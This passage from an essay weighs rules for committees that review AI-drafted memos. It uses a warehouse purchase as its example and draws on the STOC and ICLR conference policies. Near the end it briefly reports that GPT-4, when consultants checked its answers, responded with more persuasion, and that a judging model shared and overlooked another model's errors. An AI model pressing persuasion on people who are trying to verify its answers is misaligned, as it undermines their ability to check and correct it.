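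The reviews also differed in content. Those written by people were 58 per cent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32 per cent more likely to discuss its relevance. Those written by models were more than twice as likely to cover reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84 per cent more likely to cover whether the method would work at a larger scale. These percentages are approximate because another model, GPT-4o, sorted the comments into categories.

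Neither set of priorities is clearly better, but a company whose managers have a model read memos for them could change what it rewards without anyone deciding to. For example, the model's review might include questions about how the director calculated the growth forecast but none about whether the company wants to be a landlord for nine months of the year.

Banning AI-drafted memos may not stop people from writing them. The ICLR conference had forbidden AI-written reviews, and senior scientists could see each reviewer's name, but detection software still classed 21 per cent of the conference's 75,000 reviews as written by a model.

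### How one conference changed its rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a problem that a committee chair would recognise. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that authors can now use AI to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. For its 2027 meeting, STOC limited each author to five papers, made submissions public with the authors' names on them, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use language models.

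The limit did not keep submissions at their old level. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Its public list shows 1,665 submissions. There might have been more without the limit, but a limit of five doesn't restrict authors who submit only one or two. For its 2027 conference, ICLR has set a stricter limit of one paper for newcomers and allows everyone else twenty.

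The video requirement is the more interesting rule for a company. In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20 to 30 minute talk with the author visible. Authors may use AI to make the slides but must do the talking themselves, and they can't use the video to add claims missing from the paper or correct its errors. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

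Watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. Making the videos also takes authors time. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, describes spending half a week on one for an earlier meeting. That is probably near the upper limit, since it was a polished film for the public and STOC now says that polish doesn't matter. Nobody can interrupt a recording, so an author could read out a script they barely understand. A nervous speaker with an excellent paper could also lose out.

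STOC describes these rules as experiments. It will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet that the rules identify authors who understand their work.

### Six rules, roughly from cheapest to dearest

The first rule is that the author records a credence before drafting, which takes ten minutes. The finished memo then shows the starting and final credences, such as 0.60 and 0.85, with a sentence explaining the change. The main evidence for this rule comes from the debating tournaments. Its weakness is that an author who knows the committee will see the first number may choose it for effect, even if a colleague keeps it sealed until the memo is finished.

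Committee members should also take a few minutes after reading to write down a credence and their biggest doubt, before anyone speaks. Spiro cites research in which seeing other people's predictions made opinions more alike and could make the group less accurate. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment were less likely to go along with a mistaken group once they had written down their own judgement. The chair can collect the slips without names, read out the range, and then reveal the director's two numbers.

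Private judgements are still not independent, because everyone has read the same memo. If that pushes the correlation between five members' errors up to 0.7, their five numbers carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. One or two members could read only a neutral page describing the options, so that the memo's wording doesn't influence everyone. Members may also cling to the first number they write down, so the chair should ask for a second number after the discussion and treat a change as normal.

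The third rule is to attach the claim list, with a document or a named person beside each checked line. For the warehouse this might take most of a day, nearly all of it on phone calls and paperwork. Readers need the list because the experiments on political persuasion suggest that they are poor at spotting false claims unaided. Authors could easily start marking lines as checked when they have only asked the model again, so a member should pick some lines at random and ask for the documents. If five of thirty lines are wrongly marked as checked, looking up three gives a 43 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, and looking up six gives a 70 per cent chance. Readers can't use the list to find a cost that nobody thought to include.

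In an oral defence, the director answers questions without the memo. It takes everyone in the room about half an hour. Asking "Why should we buy?" prompts a speech, which may be even more persuasive if the director came to believe it while drafting. It is better to ask about the work behind the memo, such as what the landlord said about a fixed price, which customers complained about slow deliveries, or which figure was hardest to find.

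The evidence for this rule is indirect. People remembered goals less accurately when a model had written them, so a director may struggle to defend reasons that came from the model. A good defence shows that the director understands the case, but the warehouse may still not pay for itself. Defending the purchase in front of colleagues could also make the director less willing to give it up. The chair can reduce that danger by accepting "I don't know, I'll find out" as a good answer.

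For a large decision, someone else should write the opposite case, which will probably take a working day. The staged debates are the main evidence that reading both sides helps. If both writers use the same model, or similar ones, both memos may leave out the same cost. Kim and colleagues found shared errors of this kind when they used one model to mark another's answers. It scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The second writer should begin with documents and phone calls, and write a page before using a model. The chair should assign the task openly, since a junior employee may not want to be seen attacking a director's plan.

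Later scoring takes perhaps an hour, once the third year's accounts are ready. An organisation can pool everyone's memos, which gives it more claims to score than a single author would have. If authors across the company gave 60 unrelated claims a credence of 0.85, about 51 should come true, and 45 or fewer would suggest that the credences were too high. The total wouldn't show which authors were responsible, or whether AI was. Scoring tends to lapse when people change jobs, so the finance department should put the date in its calendar on the day of the vote. If managers use the scores to set bonuses, authors will start choosing claims that are certain to come true.

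### Which decisions need which rules

Here are rough, invented staff times for two decisions. In the first, an office manager wants to try a new courier on a contract that the company can cancel with a month's notice.

| Rule | Hours for the warehouse | New courier | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Private judgements | 1 | No | Yes |
| Checked claim list | 6 | Only the price | Yes |
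| Oral defence | 3 | No | Yes |
| Opposite case by someone else | 8 | No | Yes |
| Later scoring | 1 | After a month | Yes |

Following all six rules takes about 19 hours, which costs £1,150 at £60 an hour. If a bad courier would waste £400 before the company could cancel, the full procedure would cost nearly three times as much as the mistake. A month's trial will also show more about the courier than any memo could. The manager only needs to write down what they expect and check the price list.

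If buying a bad warehouse would cost the company £200,000 more than renting, the 19 hours would be worth their cost if they made that mistake just 0.6 percentage points less likely. The director originally saw a 40 per cent chance that the purchase would not pay back in time, so there is plenty of room for improvement, but no trial has measured the combined effect of these rules.

Delay may cost more than the staff time. Suppose that the rules add two weeks, that another buyer has a 2 per cent chance of taking the building in that time, and that a good purchase is worth £200,000 more than renting. The delay then costs up to £4,000 on average, and the rules are worthwhile only if they cut the chance of a bad purchase by at least about 2.6 percentage points. If two weeks would delay the purchase past the start of autumn, the company might have to pay another season's rent of £280,000, and a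 shorter procedure would be sensible.

Much of the work can happen at the same time. A colleague can write the opposite case while the director collects quotes, and the committee can set a date on which it will decide with whatever information it has. If there is time for only part of the procedure, I would keep the two written credences, the members' private judgements, and the checks on the price, rent and running costs, which determine the payback.

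### Whether authors should disclose their use of AI

STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI, but they don't have to disclose its help with grammar or clarity in their own text. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, asks for a statement on AI use in every paper, even if the authors used none.

A bare statement that a memo was drafted with AI is of little use to a committee. If nine in ten good memos and nine in ten bad ones carry the label "drafted with AI", the label has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the committee's view of a memo's quality. The label may not make readers more careful either, since warnings made no clear difference in the experiments on conspiracy theories and biased writing suggestions. If the committee marks down memos whose writers disclose AI help, writers will stop disclosing it, and the ICLR reviews suggest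 that many would go undetected.

STOC's distinction between substance and wording doesn't work well for memos either, because what looks like copy-editing can change the substance. For example, changing "could pay back" to "will pay back" changes what the director is promising.

A disclosure is more useful when the author specifies what the model contributed. The director might write, "The model suggested the arguments about deliveries and growth. I supplied the rent from our invoices. Nobody has checked the effect on orders." This takes two minutes if the director marked each reason during drafting, and members can then see where to direct their questions. Every author should complete the disclosure, including those who used no model, so that filling it in doesn't look like a confession.

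### When the only challenge comes from a model

Many memos go unchallenged because colleagues are busy, the author is the most senior person who knows the subject, or the company is very small. A model is available at any hour and faces no consequences for criticising a director's memo. At Procter & Gamble, one person with AI produced work that experts rated about as highly as the work of two people without it. Even if a model is a worse critic than a good colleague, that may not matter for a memo that no colleague would have challenged.

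STOC offered something like this in 2026. Authors could ask for a review of their draft from a tool built on Google's Gemini model and designed to check mathematical rigour. Only the authors and the scheme's organisers, not the reviewing committee, saw the result. A company could copy this arrangement, so that authors could correct mistakes but could not use a favourable review to persuade the committee.

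A model's criticism of a memo is useful because someone can check it. If the criticism is that the memo leaves out roof repairs, the director can get a quote, however the criticism arose. A report that finds no problems is much less useful. Suppose a memo has a 50 per cent chance of containing a serious gap. The model detects a gap in 60 per cent of memos that have one, and wrongly reports one in 10 per cent of memos that don't. If it reports no gap, the chance that there is one is still 31 per cent. If the model tends to miss the same things as the one that wrote the memo, and detects only 30 per cent of gaps, the chance is 44 per cent.

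Authors should ask for this criticism in a new session and in the form of questions, because when consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers, it responded with more persuasion. The Nvidia experiment is a reason not to let the criticism replace a conversation with colleagues where one is possible. An author who has nobody to ask should still run the check, then use the time saved to call people outside the company who know the answers, starting with the landlord and an insurer.
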